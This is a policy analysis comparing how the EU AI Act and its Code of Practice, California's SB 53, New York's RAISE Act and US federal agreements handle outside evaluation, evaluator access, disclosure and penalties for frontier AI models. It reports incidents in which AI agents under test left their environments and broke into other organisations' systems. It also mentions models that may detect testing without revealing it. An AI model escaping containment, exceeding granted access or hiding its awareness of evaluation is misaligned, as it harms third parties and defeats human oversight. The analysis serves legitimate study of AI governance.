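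The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

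Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could argue that its own staff are enough. The expectation of outside testing comes from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but developers may choose another way. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

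### When a developer may skip the outside evaluation

With two exceptions, developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

One exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. An exception like this is hard to avoid because only a few hundred people work full-time in the field. But the developer decides how much the missing evaluation should count.

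The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, know of no design change that would materially raise the risk, and find that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A developer can therefore avoid an outside check by relying on its own test results. The reference model need not have had an outside evaluation either. Any model on the market before the Code was published can be the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

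The comparison depends heavily on how the developer treats chance differences in scores. Suppose a developer runs five benchmarks on an old and a new model that are equally capable. If errors are independent and ties are rare, the new model has only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the old one on every benchmark. The Code therefore allows a "negligible margin of error" and lets developers disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Developers must also build in a wide safety margin for measurement error, which makes the comparison stricter. Under a generous reading, a series of models could pass, each slightly more capable than the last.

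A developer that uses either exception must justify it in its Model Report, the document it sends to the Commission's AI Office. The Office can challenge a weak justification, though probably after the model is on sale.

### What "appropriate" access means

The Code entitles outside evaluators to the same kinds of resources as the developer's own testing teams. These include, "as appropriate", the model's activations, word probabilities and written reasoning, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough computing power and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. On paper, this covers much of the white-box access in AL3, the deepest of the three access levels defined by Charnock and colleagues.

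The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the standard is what the evaluation needs rather than what the developer finds convenient. An evaluator has a good case for seeing a model's activations when testing whether the model has identified a likely test without revealing this in its output, but not when checking a quiz score. However, the Code gives evaluators no quick way to appeal if a developer disagrees, and it lets developers take security risks into account.

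The Code also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. This is meant to keep the evaluator's test questions secret. These provisions do not give evaluators a right to publish their findings. That omission matters because Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

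### What the Commission can see and do

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. This is much closer to CLIA than to the FDA's premarket review, because the developer establishes the model's safety itself, as a laboratory establishes its test's accuracy, and an official may check afterwards. Developers must publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish one for a "similarly safe" model.

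Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the Act, one ground for a fine is supplying the Commission with incorrect or misleading information. An exaggerated benchmark score in a press release is not covered by this ground unless the developer repeats it to the Commission or uses it to meet one of its duties.

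The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation would work, and its terms are better than almost any private evaluator has obtained:

- The Commission can order access to a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, up to and beyond the access that employees have.
- It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did.
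- It can appoint outside experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and they must declare their interests.
- In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act.

The rule on contracts does not automatically bar anyone. This is sensible because many of the best-qualified evaluators have worked for a developer, but the Commission must decide which ties are close enough to disqualify an evaluator.

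Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's drafters had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

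Martino Lena (2026) makes a different criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. This is largely true of public disclosure, but signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request.

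### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

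When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A system card can serve this purpose. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. If it did use some, the law does not require it to publish their report or say what access they had.

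The enacted law does not require annual third-party audits. According to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill did, but only from 2030, so that the new auditing industry had time to grow. Those audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, not whether its claims were true.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million.

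The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would not protect a developer that hid an alarming result, but it might protect one that tested carelessly, got a low score and believed it, even though poor elicitation is among the most likely reasons for a reassuring claim to be wrong. Inflated mathematics scores are unrelated to catastrophic risk, so the ban doesn't cover them, but ordinary consumer-protection law might.

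Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. The law's whistleblower protections reduce this problem somewhat, since employees may know about a false statement that no outsider could detect.

### New York's RAISE Act

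New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

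The main difference may turn out to be the regulator. The act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that power to require more detail about tests and evaluators without a new law. But its rules would have to stay within the statute, and a court struck down the FDA's rule on LDTs after finding that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority.

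### Licensed verifiers, federal agreements and the fight over state law

Some state legislators have proposed licensing private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to judge whether AI developers take enough care. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve such bodies. Developers certified by one would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence would be a strong incentive to seek an outside check, though such legal protection can also encourage lenient audits.

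AI developers submit their models for US federal testing voluntarily. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. The agreements give the centre no power to demand a model or to penalise a false claim. Submitting models to Britain's AISI is also voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

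The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into writing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to free developers from SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

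| Regime | Who tests | Who sees the evidence | What is public | If a claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | The developer, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies; the Commission may also test | The AI Office gets the full Model Report | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a breach or for misleading the Commission |
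| California's SB 53 | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | The state gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework, summaries of risk assessments and results, and whether outsiders took part | Up to $1 million per violation, for statements about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | The state gets disclosures and incident reports | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
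| US federal agreements | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the developer consents | The centre and the developer | No fixed minimum | No penalty under the agreements |

### Models that never leave the company

A frontier model that only its developer uses may fall outside the AI Act's rules for models because it is never placed on the EU market. A laboratory-developed test falls outside the FDA's device rules for a similar reason, since the laboratory never sells it as a kit. Article 2 of the Act, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers companies that place an AI *system* on the EU market or put it into service, which can include using it themselves. For general-purpose *models*, the same sentence mentions only placing on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the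 market or put into service.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can still apply once a developer releases a system to its own staff, or once people in the EU use the output of an internal system running abroad. This is persuasive for the Act's rules on systems, but the duties to evaluate dangerous models fall under its rules on models. Under the preamble, models used for purely internal processes that don't affect other people's rights are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble can guide how a court reads the Act, but it cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

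The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI's into Hugging Face and Anthropic's into three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exclusion.

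The Commission has at least three possible answers. The exclusion covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it might not protect tests on a model that customers could already buy. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on which version was tested.

The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent loose on the internet is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that definition does not fit an accidental release well.

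Finally, the Commission could treat the incidents as evidence that a developer had failed to assess the risks of models it sells. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. The Code supports this reading because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This argument is good if the model later goes on sale, but much weaker if it never does.

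The comparison with LDTs is imperfect because patients or their doctors choose a laboratory's test, whereas Hugging Face was not a customer for the agent that broke into it. In both fields, whether a product is sold is a poor measure of how many people it can affect, but an internal AI model can harm even people who have no dealings with its developer. The Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market would do little about a model that its developer never meant to sell.

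California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with the developer's public claims. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, because most of the listed kinds involve death or injury. If an agent only broke into a few computers, the developer might not have to report it. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, if the Act applies to the incident.

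### Which powers regulators have used

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

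Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open soon, a fine would not follow quickly, because the Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

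The Commission's other powers over frontier models, including compelled access to weights and emergency bans, therefore remain largely or wholly untested, as does its willingness to reject a developer's excuse for skipping an outside evaluation. SB 53's ban on false statements also appears untested in court, and the RAISE Act's requirements do not apply until January.

If the Commission fines a developer over an internal test, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The judges would then have to decide whether a law written for products on the market covers what a company does with its own product in-house, which is much the same question the Texas court faced with LDTs.
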